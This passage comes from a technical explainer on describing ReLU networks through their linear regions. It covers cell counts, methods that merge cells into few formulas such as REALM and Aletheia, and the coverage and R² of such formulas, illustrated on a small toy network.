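For random points, by contrast, the ratio was above 0.8 in networks of 40 to 60 units. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the cells near the data and has little effect on distant ones. Their choice of random points weakens the comparison. They drew the points from a ball of radius 1, whereas a typical MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is about 9 units from the origin. The random points were therefore close together and might have shared cells for that reason alone.

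*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives more detailed counts. The researchers reduced each MNIST image to between 2 and 20 numbers by keeping only the directions in which the images vary most, and trained networks with three hidden layers. They ran 10,000 test images through each network and counted the occupied cells. The table shows this count as a percentage of the number of images.

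| Units per layer | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 10 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| 15 | 4.9% | 34.2% | 74.3% | 78.3% |
| 25 | 12.4% | 73.4% | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| 50 | 31.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

With 25 units per layer, increasing the number of inputs from two to four reduced the number of images per occupied cell from about eight to less than 1.4.

Additional layers had a smaller effect. On an artificial data set with two inputs and seven classes, 2,000 test points fell into an average of 607 cells in networks with three layers of 25 units, and 44% of those cells contained only one point. With five layers, the points fell into 822 cells, and 54% contained only one point.

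### What the cells reveal about the class, layer by layer

The same researchers measured how much information, in bits, an input's cell gives about its class, which they call routing information. It is 0 when knowing the cell doesn't help predict the class, and reaches its maximum, 3.32 bits for the MNIST test images, when the cell identifies the class completely. In narrow networks with ten inputs, routing information rose from about 0.95 bits after the first layer to about 2.0 after the third.

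Some of this rise was inevitable because each layer only subdivides the cells of the layers before it, so the routing information measured on the sample cannot fall. When every point has its own cell, the measure reaches its maximum even if the network has learned nothing. The researchers tested this by training networks on shuffled labels for the seven-class data. A network with three layers of 25 units still had 2.43 bits of routing information about the true classes, compared with 2.54 after normal training, although it labeled only 15.9% of test points correctly. In a network with five units per layer, shuffling the labels reduced the figure from 1.95 to 1.41 bits. High routing information is therefore weak evidence of learning unless most cells contain several points.

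The researchers also grouped cells whose affine maps had nearly the same weights. After the first layer, no two cells could be grouped, because every change in the on/off pattern adds or removes a unit's output. In later layers, more cells had similar maps on average, though 232 of the 560 curves plotted for individual networks moved in the opposite direction at some point. In the toy network, cells can have similar maps when u is off, because it then no longer matters which first-layer units are on. But the grouping leaves out the constants in the formulas, so two cells in the same group may still need different formulas.

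Each of these maps describes all of a layer's outputs at once. A first layer can have a different map in every cell, even though each of its neurons has only two formulas, one for when it is on and one for when it is off.

### Which targets have a usable exact description

For networks with ten units in every hidden layer, the table gives upper limits on how many formulas an exact description in terms of the original inputs could need. The third-layer limits come from the bound by Serra and colleagues, and the true maximum may be lower.

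| Target | 2 inputs | 10 or more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer pre-activation | 1 | 1 |
| First-layer output | 2 | 2 |
| Second-layer pre-activation | 56 | 1,024 |
| Third-layer pre-activation | 3,136 | 616,666 |

One or two formulas can always describe a first-layer neuron exactly, though each formula may have many terms. An exact description of a second-layer neuron is practical if only a few first-layer units feed into it. With three such units, its pre-activation needs at most eight formulas, however many inputs the network has. With more than a few units, an analyst will usually have to approximate.

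One way around this is to use the first-layer outputs as the variables. A second-layer pre-activation is then the same weighted sum of those outputs for every input. But the reader has to know what each first-layer unit measures, and the sum may have hundreds of terms.

With wide inputs, the problem appears after a single layer of ReLUs. A network with 784 input pixels and 128 first-layer units can have up to 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) on/off patterns in that layer. Sattelberg and colleagues found that nearly every MNIST image had its own cell in a network of this size, so an exact description of the output would need almost as many formulas as there are images. However, the number of cells does not measure how much the formulas differ. If neighboring cells mostly have similar formulas, a few formulas may still come close to the network's output on most inputs.

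## Merging exact regions into a few larger ones

Merging replaces the exact formulas of several cells with one approximate formula. This shortens the description, but the new formula is slightly wrong almost everywhere it applies.

In the toy network, suppose we keep the left-hand cell, where z = 0, and merge the other three, whose exact formulas are 2·x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The best single affine formula for all three is about 1.08·x1 + 0.65. It has no x2 term because the +x2 in the top cell and the −x2 in the bottom cell cancel. At (0.5, 0.25) the merged formula gives 1.19, whereas the network gives 1. Over the whole square, the two remaining formulas have an R² of 0.90.

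The merged formula also applies over a wider area. Before merging, the point (0.5, 0.25) was 0.18 from the nearest wall of its cell. After merging, the nearest input that uses the other formula is 0.56 away, so a small change to the input is less likely to change its explanation.

### Merging cells with similar formulas

Sudjianto and colleagues built a toolkit called Aletheia that lists the cells containing training data, with the number of examples in each and the accuracy of its formula. One of their networks had four layers of 40 units and predicted credit risk from 35 variables. Aletheia listed 7,423 cells for this network, and 98.2% of them contained a single training example or examples of only one class.

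The table also reports how well each cell's formula predicts the rest of the training data. In a case study on mortgage defaults, the formula from the largest cell had an AUC of 0.834 on the full training set, compared with 0.848 for the whole network. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When one cell's formula does this well across the training set, most of the other cells probably have similar formulas or matter little.

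Their merging algorithm has four steps:

1. Write each cell's coefficients and constant as a list of numbers, and compute the average of its training examples as its center.
2. Merge the cells with the most similar lists, allowing merges only between cells whose centers are close together.
3. Absorb any group with too few examples, such as fewer than 30, into the nearest large group.
4. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the examples in each group.

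The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times on four data sets. The score is mean squared error (lower is better) for the first and third rows and AUC for the others.

| Data | Network | After merging | Average number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one input | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
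| Credit risk | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging worked worst where the true pattern is curved. On the credit data, it usually left one or two regions, and in one run a single logistic regression replaced all 7,423 formulas. However, step 4 fits the new models to the true labels rather than the network's predictions, so this result shows that one formula can match the network's accuracy, but not that it closely reproduces the network's predictions.

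The mortgage network was much smaller, with two layers of five units, and merging reduced its 62 cells to three regions. The largest holds 85% of the training loans, and credit score and loan-to-value ratio matter most there. In a smaller region, where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important variable is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. These descriptions are useful but don't specify exactly which loans belong in each region. To place a loan, Sudjianto and colleagues run the original network, find the loan's cell and look up the merged region in a table. If the cell isn't in the table, they use the nearest cells that are.

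### Grouping cells by activation pattern

An alternative is to compare the cells' on/off patterns. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of nearby cells as the basic elements for describing a network. Since neighboring cells usually differ in the state of only one unit, they suggested using the Hamming distance between two cells' patterns (the number of units whose states differ) as a proxy for the difference between their affine maps.

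Black and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in works only if no unit has unusually large weights. If the toy network's output were h1 + 100·h2, the right-hand and top cells would still differ in one unit, but their formulas would differ by 100·(x1 − x2). Comparing the coefficients directly, as Sudjianto and colleagues do, would reveal the difference.

Black and colleagues clustered the patterns of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found groups that made sense to a reader. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials. The researchers did not fit a formula to each group. They were also unsure whether the approach was worth the effort, because many directions in the model's activations had the same meaning in every cell.

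Two other methods do fit formulas but group inputs by the numerical values of the hidden units. *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (2021), or MLM, clusters the outputs of each hidden layer and groups inputs that fall in the same cluster at every layer. It then merges these groups and fits a linear model to each merged group, using real examples and slightly altered copies labeled by the network. In *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024), Seo and Li train a deep network alongside a shallow one that is equivalent to a two-layer mixture of linear models.

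Hidden values can be a poor guide to which formula applies. In the toy network, the inputs (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0) are both in the right-hand cell and follow z = 2·x1. Their hidden values are (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). Any input in the left-hand cell has hidden values (0, 0), which are much closer to (0.1, 0.1) than (0.9, 0.9) is. Clustering by hidden values would tend to group (0.1, 0) with the left-hand cell, where a different formula applies.

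### How REALM builds its regions

REALM, the method of Cheng and colleagues, clusters on/off patterns, so each of its regions is a union of whole cells. The patterns come from a wide one-layer network (the "student") trained to imitate a deep one (the "teacher"). For tabular data, the teacher has hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the student has one hidden layer of 256. The student's training objective gives a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's outputs and 0.3 to matching the true labels.

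A single layer gives shorter patterns and fewer cells, and Cheng and colleagues call the number of cells manageable. The one-layer formula still allows more than 10^28 cells for a student with 256 units and 19 inputs, but the problem stays manageable because the training data can occupy no more cells than there are examples.

The second stage records each example's pattern as a list of ones and zeros and sorts the patterns into K clusters. Each cluster has a center, a list of numbers of the same length. The distance from a pattern s to a center μ is the average over the hidden units of

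(1 + (ω − 1)·s_j) × (s_j − μ_j)²

where s_j is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. A mismatch counts ω times as much when the unit is on for that input. The weight ω was 10 for one data set and 2 for the rest.

In the toy network, suppose the two centers are (1, 1) and (0, 0), the patterns of the right-hand and left-hand cells. The top cell's pattern, (1, 0), differs from each center in one unit, so an unweighted distance gives a tie. With a weight of ω = 2, its distance is 0.5 to the first center and 1 to the second, so it joins the right-hand cell. The bottom cell does the same, which gives the three-cell region from the start of this section. But like Hamming distance, the weighted distance still ignores how strongly each unit affects the output.

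REALM then divides each input's membership among the clusters according to these distances. Training gradually concentrates this membership until most inputs belong almost entirely to one cluster, at least on the tabular data and MNIST.

The third stage fits a linear model in each region, using a lasso penalty meant to push unneeded coefficients to zero. If a region has too few examples, REALM adds artificial ones near the region's average and uses the teacher to label them. The final prediction is an average of the linear models' outputs, weighted by the input's proportions. For images, the formulas use features from a small convolutional network instead of pixels, so a reader also has to work out what each feature detects.

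Finally, REALM trains an "explanatory gate", a logistic regression that predicts an input's region from the input variables. It scores each region with a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the one with the highest score. In a data set on forest types, for example, a higher elevation favors region 29 over region 26.

### How well the merged formulas predict

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular and three image data sets, with five runs on each. The table gives the average test scores on the tabular data, with root-mean-square error (lower is better) in the first two columns and AUC in the third.

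| Model | Hourly bike rentals | California house prices | Forest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Student | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| One linear or logistic model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| SEE-Net | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| MLM, before merging | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| Regions in REALM | 50 | 150 | 30 |

REALM roughly halved the squared error of a single linear model on the first two data sets. Its lead over the earlier methods is harder to judge, because the baselines may have failed to train properly in two cases. MLM did far worse than one linear model on the bike data, as did SEE-Net on the house prices, and both results varied greatly between runs.

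The drop from the student to REALM is more informative. On the bike data, REALM's squared error is about 2.5 times the student's. The student is probably quite nonlinear within the 50 regions, because a linear model in each region could come close to matching a student that was nearly affine there.

On the image data, REALM beat SEE-Net on all three datasets and nearly matched the teacher on MNIST. Its regions also looked meaningful. One MNIST region contained strongly slanted 1s, and another contained thin, upright 1s. On CIFAR-10, close-ups of dogs' heads and full-body shots fell into different regions.

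In one test, Cheng and colleagues replaced each linear model with a constant, such as the region's average. Performance fell on all six data sets, so the linear models add to what the division into regions achieves.

They also tested the three methods on artificial data with five known linear regions. REALM's boundaries came closest to the true ones, while MLM missed most of two regions and SEE-Net cut across several boundaries. REALM's result is encouraging, but the data had only two inputs and exactly five flat pieces, which makes the problem much easier than analyzing a real network.

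### Can a person read the regions?

The gate predicts REALM's regions very accurately on most of the data sets. Its AUC was 0.988 for bike rentals, 1.000 for forest types and 0.974 for Flowers, a set of flower photographs. For house prices, which had 150 regions, the AUC was only 0.738.

However, an accurate gate may still be too long to read. For forest types, the gate kept all 54 input variables in the largest region, and a full description of 30 regions could need 1,620 coefficients. For house prices, the gate kept an average of 1.4 of the eight variables in the largest region, which makes it easy to read, but it was the least accurate gate.

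REALM greatly reduces the number of local formulas but hardly shortens them. In the largest region, the lasso kept an average of 17.3 of 19 variables for bike rentals, all eight for house prices and 2,290 of 2,304 features for MNIST.

Even so, the differences between the formulas can be informative. A house's age raises its predicted price in one region and lowers it in another. A single linear model would average the two effects.

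In another ablation, Cheng and colleagues used the gate to choose the regions and then refitted the linear models. The largest loss was 1.6%, on Flowers, and the results for bike rentals and house prices improved slightly. This version has an explicit rule for every new input that can be applied without the student network. Its regions are no longer unions of cells, but it predicts about as well. The patterns seem useful for finding a good division, while the exact cell boundaries seem to matter much less.

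### More regions, less stable assignments

With more regions, each formula can fit more closely, but a small change to an input is more likely to switch it to a different formula. Cheng and colleagues analyze this in an idealized setting with K regions. Each region's score is a weighted sum of the input's values, and the input is assigned to the region with the highest score. An input's margin is the difference between its highest and second-highest scores.

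Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs each input variable, and no region's list of weights has a length greater than B. Let r be the margin divided by 2σB. When r is greater than √(2·ln(K − 1)), the probability that the input changes region is at most

exp(−½ × (r − √(2·ln(K − 1)))²)

With r = 5, this upper limit is about 1.5% for 10 regions and 18% for 150. The calculation holds the margin fixed, but adding regions will often reduce the margin too.

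With more regions, each one also has fewer examples. The house-price data has 13,209 training examples, an average of 88 for each of the 150 regions. With so few examples, small coefficients can be hard to distinguish from noise. According to the analysis, the smallest coefficient the lasso can reliably detect grows in proportion to √K, assuming that the true formulas are sparse and the regions are already known. Neither assumption holds for REALM in practice.

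Cheng and colleagues tried between 5 and 200 regions, and the best number depended on the data set. Error on bike rentals was lowest with 10 regions, at 134.7, although the main comparison used 50 to match earlier work. Predictions for house prices and forest types kept improving as regions were added, while those for two of the three image data sets got worse. These tests measure predictive performance, not how often a slightly altered input changes region, so the evidence for stable assignments is mostly theoretical.

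### Three ways to draw a region

REALM and its predecessors define regions by what happens inside the network. An analyst can also define them by a rule on the inputs, such as "x1 is above 0", or by assigning each input to the formula that fits it best. The toy network allows a direct comparison of the three methods. R² is computed over the whole square, using the formula assigned to each point.

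| Method | Regions | Formulas | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | all inputs | x1 + 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Activation pattern | left-hand cell; other three cells | 0; 1.08·x1 + 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Rule on the inputs | x1 below 0; x1 above 0 | 0.5·x1 + 0.42; 1.5·x1 + 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Best-fitting formula | chosen separately for each input | x1 + 0.4; x1 + 0.8 | 0.96 |

The rule on x1 does slightly better than the grouping by pattern, even though it cuts the top and bottom cells in half. Once formulas are approximate, the cell walls are not always the best places to divide the inputs. A short rule like this is also the easiest to read and apply, but it may miss the places where a network with many inputs changes its behavior.

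Clustering can also produce rules on the inputs. *The sexual brain, genes, and cognition* uses K-LIME to explain a model's predictions from brain data. K-LIME clusters the inputs around centers and fits a linear surrogate in each cluster. The researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the highest R² between the surrogates and the model. A new input belongs to the cluster with the nearest center, so the assignment is clear, but a center with many coordinates may be hard to describe in words.

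Choosing the best-fitting formula for each input gives the highest R² in the table, but the comparison is unfair because the choice depends on the network's output. At (0.5, 0.25), for example, the two formulas give 0.9 and 1.3, and we know 0.9 is better only after running the network and getting 1. Without running the network on a new input, the method gives two possible answers and no way to choose between them.

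With enough formulas, this kind of assignment can make a worthless description look excellent. The toy network's output is always between 0 and 2, so one of the ten constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9 is always within 0.1 of it. These constants account for every input with high accuracy, but they don't describe how the output depends on x1 or x2.

Best-fit assignment can still be a useful first step if the analyst then finds a rule that reproduces it. In the toy network, x1 + 0.4 is the better formula when both inputs are between −0.6 and 0.6, and x1 + 0.8 is better everywhere else. With this rule, the R² of 0.96 is valid. In a larger network, the rule will misassign some inputs, so the analyst has to score the formulas using the regions the rule assigns. Choosing a small set of formulas that covers most inputs is a separate problem that also requires such a rule.

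### Training a network to have few pieces

Anyone who controls training can limit the number of pieces from the start. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) does this for recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden values back in at each step. Only P of the hidden units have a ReLU and the rest are linear, so the update from one step to the next has at most 2^P affine pieces, however many linear units there are.

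They trained these networks to reproduce two chaotic systems. One ReLU, which gives two pieces, was enough to capture the overall structure of the Rössler system. The Lorenz system needed two ReLUs and used three pieces. Both results closely match minimal descriptions that mathematicians had constructed by hand. Across 20 training runs, the pieces stayed in nearly the same places, whereas those of ordinary piecewise-linear recurrent networks varied a lot.

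Reproducing the systems' full geometry took more ReLUs than the smallest versions had, but even the larger networks used few of the available pieces. With ten ReLUs, a network trained on the Rössler system used 45 of 1,024 possible pieces, and four of them covered 80% of the data.

*Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2025) tested the approach on other tasks. In one, a network had to remember eight symbols for 200 steps and then repeat them. A single ReLU often gave perfect recall, and networks made entirely of ReLUs did worst. In another, the network had to add two marked numbers from a long list. Purely linear networks cannot do this, and adding one ReLU reduced the error by orders of magnitude.

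Other tasks needed many more pieces. Turning written commands into sequences of actions took 32 ReLUs in each of two connected networks to reach over 99.9% accuracy. On a set of 11 tasks, networks with few ReLUs did best when training data was scarce, but fully nonlinear ones did best when it was plentiful. A strict limit on the number of pieces can therefore reduce performance.

The limit of 2^P pieces applies to a single step. Over k steps, the patterns can combine in up to 2^(kP) ways, so the exact formula for the final output can still vary greatly between inputs. Almost-linear training also produces a new network, which may solve the task differently from the one an analyst wanted to explain. To explain an existing network, the analyst still has to merge its cells.

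## Coverage: how many inputs a formula accounts for

Coverage can mean two things. Region coverage is the share of inputs that fall in a formula's region. Tolerance coverage is the share of inputs on which the formula's error stays within a stated tolerance.

A formula can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Extending a formula's region to include every input makes its region coverage 100%, however poor the fit, while tolerance coverage depends on the errors. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) use "coverage" to mean tolerance coverage, the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit. They recommend reporting it with a definition of the neighborhood where the formula is supposed to hold.

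### Both measures on the toy network

Each of the toy network's four exact formulas has a region coverage of 25%, because the four triangles have equal areas. The formula x1 + 2/3, applied to the whole square, has a region coverage of 100%.

To find the tolerance coverage of x1 + 2/3, let m be the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The network's output is then always x1 + m. In the right-hand cell, for example, m equals x1, which gives 2·x1, and in the top cell m equals x2, which gives x1 + x2. The formula's error is therefore the difference between m and 2/3. Inputs with m below some number t form a smaller square, which takes up t² of the full one. The share of inputs with an error of at most e is

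(2/3 + e)² − (2/3 − e)² = 8e/3

for e up to 1/3. This is about 27% at e = 0.1 and 53% at e = 0.2. The formula applies everywhere, but it is exactly right only along the outline of one square.

The exact formulas also come close to the network's output just outside their own cells. Applied to the whole square, 2·x1 is within 0.1 of the network on 29.9% of inputs, a slightly larger share than for x1 + 2/3. Farther from its cell, its errors are large. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits a formula's overall error into the error inside a region and the error outside it, each weighted by its share of inputs. For 2·x1, the mean squared error is 0 in the right-hand cell and 10/9 elsewhere, so the overall error is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 10/9 = 5/6.

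### Which inputs count

Both kinds of coverage depend on how the inputs are distributed. If x1 only takes values between 0 and 1, the region coverage of 2·x1 doubles to 50% and that of the left-hand cell's formula falls to zero, but the tolerance coverage of x1 + 2/3 does not change. If instead both inputs stay between −0.3 and 0.3, each cell still holds 25% of inputs, but x1 + 2/3 is never within 0.2 of the network's output, because m is at most 0.3.

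When there are many input dimensions, a region's share of the volume can be very different from its share of the data. MNIST images have a black margin, so in practically all of them, ten given corner pixels are below a tenth of full brightness. The region where this holds takes up one ten-billionth of the volume of all possible images.

Counting the grid points in a region estimates its volume, which can differ from its share of the data. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) used a dense grid of two-dimensional inputs to compute the share of inputs in each region. It summarized the shares by their entropy, which is highest when all regions have equal shares. The entropy leveled off in networks more than 512 units wide, which the paper attributes to the additional regions lying outside the data. But the widest network had 9,998 regions and an entropy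 of 9.210, the maximum for that many regions (the natural logarithm of 9,998). A grid of about 10,000 points would produce this result if nearly every point had its own region, and the entropy could then rise no further, wherever the data was.

Training can also make cells near the data differ from typical cells. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that, late in training, cells move away from data points and toward the decision boundary. Gaines and Bi found in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) that cells containing data tend to have more neighbors than empty ones. To describe a network's usual behavior, an analyst should normally measure coverage as a share of held-out data and say which data was used.

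### Coverage at every tolerance

Comparing formulas at a single tolerance can be misleading. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed plotting the share of points within tolerance against the tolerance. To draw the curve for n points, one sorts their errors from smallest to largest and moves up by 1/n at each error. The table gives the share within tolerance at four tolerances for three formulas, each applied to the toy network's whole square. The last formula is the network's average output, a baseline that any useful formula should beat.

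| Tolerance | x1 + 2/3 | 2·x1 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 53.3% | 34.8% | 16.7% |
| 1/3 | 88.9% | 41.0% | 27.8% |

The first two curves cross at a tolerance of about 0.115. Below that, 2·x1 covers more inputs, and above it x1 + 2/3 does. Bi and Bennett describe a similar choice between a model that fits almost all the data loosely and one that fits most of it closely but has very large errors on a few points. They also show that the area above the curve estimates the average error. That area is 0.20 for x1 + 2/3 and 0.67 for 2·x1.

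When a single coverage number is necessary, the tolerance should depend on how large an error matters to the reader. This is hard to judge for a neuron in the middle of a network, because its output has no natural unit. The analyst can set the tolerance as a fraction of the target's standard deviation. For the toy output, whose standard deviation is 0.62, a tolerance of 0.1 is about a sixth. The analyst can also substitute the formula for the neuron and see how much the network's final output changes. Either way, the analyst should choose the tolerance before looking at the results, since a looser one always gives equal or higher coverage.

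### Sets of formulas

The coverage of a set of formulas is usually less than the sum of their separate coverages, because an input that two formulas cover counts only once. In the toy network, the region "x1 above 0" contains 50% of inputs and "x2 above 0.5" contains 25%. They overlap on 12.5%, so together they cover 62.5% and leave a gap of 37.5%. The second region adds 12.5% to the coverage of the first, and this added coverage is called its marginal gain. If the two regions have different formulas, the description also needs a rule for the overlap.

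*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a method for choosing a small set from a large collection of local formulas. The method works on any model whose outputs are available. The candidates can come from LIME or a similar method, or an analyst could use the exact formulas of a ReLU network's cells.

The method first computes a loss matrix, with one row for each formula and one column for each input. Each entry is the error between the formula's output and the model's output on that input. Here is the matrix for five formulas and the toy network's four test points, using absolute errors.

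| Formula | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.6) | (−0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x1 + 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Next, the method marks each entry as within tolerance or not. At a tolerance of 0.2, x1 + 2/3 covers all four points and each exact formula covers one. At 0.1, every formula covers exactly one point. An input is covered if at least one formula in the chosen set is within tolerance there.

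The method must then choose the k formulas that together cover the most inputs. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Checking every set of five from 500 candidates would mean scoring about 255 billion sets. Seppäläinen and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the formula that covers the most inputs not yet covered, until it has chosen k formulas. The method then assigns every input to the chosen formula with the lowest error on it.

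The next table shows the greedy choices over the toy network's whole square, at a tolerance of 0.2. Figures are rounded.

| Step | Formula added | Marginal gain | Greedy coverage | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + 2/3 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 2·x1 | 17.4% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 15.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 4 | x1 + x2 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 100% |

The greedy algorithm does as well as possible for the first three steps, but not at the fourth. The best set of four consists of the exact formulas, which together cover every input. The algorithm can't reach this set because it has already chosen x1 + 2/3 and never removes a formula.

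### Why the greedy algorithm cannot do very badly

On its own, 2·x1 covers 34.8% of inputs at this tolerance. Its gain in the second step is half that, because x1 + 2/3 already covers the other half of those inputs. A formula's marginal gain can never grow as the set grows, because each input is counted only once. This property, called submodularity, limits how far the greedy result can fall below the best one.

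Suppose the best set of k formulas covers a share B of the inputs, and the greedy set has covered a share C so far. Adding all k of the best formulas to the greedy set would raise its coverage to at least B, a gain of at least B − C. Coverage is submodular, so the gains from adding each formula separately sum to at least this joint gain, and at least one formula must add (B − C)/k or more. The greedy algorithm picks the formula with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to B.

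After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times B, so the greedy set covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of what the best set covers. This minimum is 67% for five formulas and falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k increases. Seppäläinen and colleagues credit the result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues.

The guarantee compares the greedy set only with other sets drawn from the same candidates, so it doesn't ensure a good result if all the candidates are poor. It also requires the score being maximized to be submodular. *Gap Detection* (2026), which uses the same proof for a different selection problem, warns that multiplying coverage by an average quality score can destroy submodularity. Adding two submodular scores preserves it. Seppäläinen and colleagues do this in a "balanced" version of their method, which gives equal weight to coverage and to the reduction in average error.

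### When five formulas are enough

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested their method on twelve data sets, with models that included neural networks and random forests. They usually generated 500 local formulas and then reduced them to a smaller set. With about five formulas, the average error on test data was often close to that of the full set, and sometimes lower. Using more than five brought little improvement.

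The chosen formulas could also be informative. On an artificial data set with four clusters, each with its own linear rule, the method recovered coefficients close to the true ones. For a model that distinguishes two kinds of particle jet, four formulas agreed with the predictions of physical theory.

However, a set of formulas can match 500 local formulas without matching the model. In one test, the researchers took 100 LIME formulas on each of four data sets and compared the greedy choice of five with the best possible five. The greedy sets reached 97% to 99% of the best coverage, far above the guarantee, but their average coverage was 78% to 86%. Even the best sets left 13% to 20% of inputs uncovered, so covering those inputs would have taken more formulas, better ones or a looser tolerance, rather than a better search.

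One description can have a lower average error than another and still cover fewer inputs. On Adult, a set of census records, a single linear formula had a lower average error on test data than even the full set of local formulas, but it was within tolerance on only about 60% of the data, less than the local formulas covered.

The tolerance in these experiments was usually the 30th percentile of the model's own training errors. Average error changed little when the researchers moved the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles. This scale makes sense for replacing a model with a simpler predictor, because errors much smaller than the model's own hardly matter. It is less suitable for describing what a network computes, because the description of an inaccurate network would be held to a looser standard.

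Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of explanation. Each explanation is a small set of concepts, such as "harbour", that is enough to preserve an image classifier's answer or whose removal changes it. They also selected explanations greedily, after excluding images that their methods could not explain even with all the concepts. In each of the four cases they highlight, such as correctly recognized cars, at least one version of their method covered every remaining image with five explanations or fewer. When they pooled images from several cases, each explanation covered a much smaller share.

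### Coverage that depends on seeing the answer

As with any best-fit assignment, a reader needs the network's output to know which of ExplainReduce's formulas fits a new input.

In the toy network, a poor rule for choosing between formulas can halve coverage. At a tolerance of 0.2, at least one of x1 + 0.4 and x1 + 0.8 is close enough on 96% of inputs. If a reader uses the second formula when x1 is positive and the first when it is negative, coverage falls to 48%, because the sign of x1 gives no information about m and the rule is no better than choosing at random. The earlier rule, which depends on whether m is above 0.6, keeps coverage at 96%.

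Seppäläinen and colleagues assign each test input to the formula of its nearest training example. They acknowledge that this has obvious limitations but report that it works reasonably well. Their test errors are therefore a fair measure of the whole procedure, while their training coverage is an upper limit on what a reader could achieve with the same formulas.

### The inputs left over

Tolerance coverage counts an input as a miss whether its error is just over the tolerance or far over it. At a tolerance of 0.2, x1 + 2/3 misses 47% of the toy network's inputs. About 25% of the inputs are misses in a frame along the edge of the square, where the error is at most 1/3. The other 22% are around the center, where the error reaches 2/3 because the network outputs 0 at the center and the formula gives 2/3.

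Choosing formulas by coverage also neglects rare inputs. A formula that perfectly explains an unusual 1% of inputs ranks below one that adds another 2% of ordinary inputs. For the mortgage network that Sudjianto and colleagues simplified, describing only the largest region would give high coverage but omit the smaller region where most borrowers defaulted, which is the region a lender most needs to understand.

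The inputs a formula misses may also come mainly from particular groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how accurately simple surrogates imitated a model for different subgroups, and found accuracy gaps of up to 13.5%. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so an analyst cannot assume that the minority is the group to check.

One response is to make the leftover inputs identifiable. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train small networks alongside a large one, and the system outputs "yes" if any of them does. The small networks are simple enough to verify formally. One small network accounted for between 75% and 94% of the system's correct "yes" outputs, depending on the data set. The system flags the rest for closer scrutiny, and they note that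 these may be the more complex or unusual cases. The flagging works because the small networks are part of the system, whereas a formula written after training can flag leftover inputs only if its region identifies them.

A coverage report should therefore include the size of the uncovered remainder, the largest error found in it and a description of its inputs. Sampling can still miss rare failures. If a set of formulas covers all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, the uncovered share could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. An analyst has to search for such inputs deliberately, for example by checking the cells that contain few data points.

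## R²: how well a formula fits inside its region

R² compares a formula's errors with those of a constant equal to the target's average.

### One target on one region

To compute R², take the inputs in the region and find two numbers. One is the formula's mean squared error, measured against the network. The other is the target's variance, which is the mean squared error of the constant. Then

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance)

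The constant itself therefore scores 0, and a formula that does worse than the constant has a negative R².

The toy network's output is x1 + m, where m is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The formula x1 + 2/3 replaces m with its average, so its mean squared error is the variance of m, which is 1/18. Since x1 has variance 1/3 and is uncorrelated with m, the output's variance is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18. R² is therefore 1 − (1/18)/(7/18) = 6/7, or 0.857. The formula 2·x1 has a mean squared error of 5/6 over the whole square, so its R² there is −1.14.

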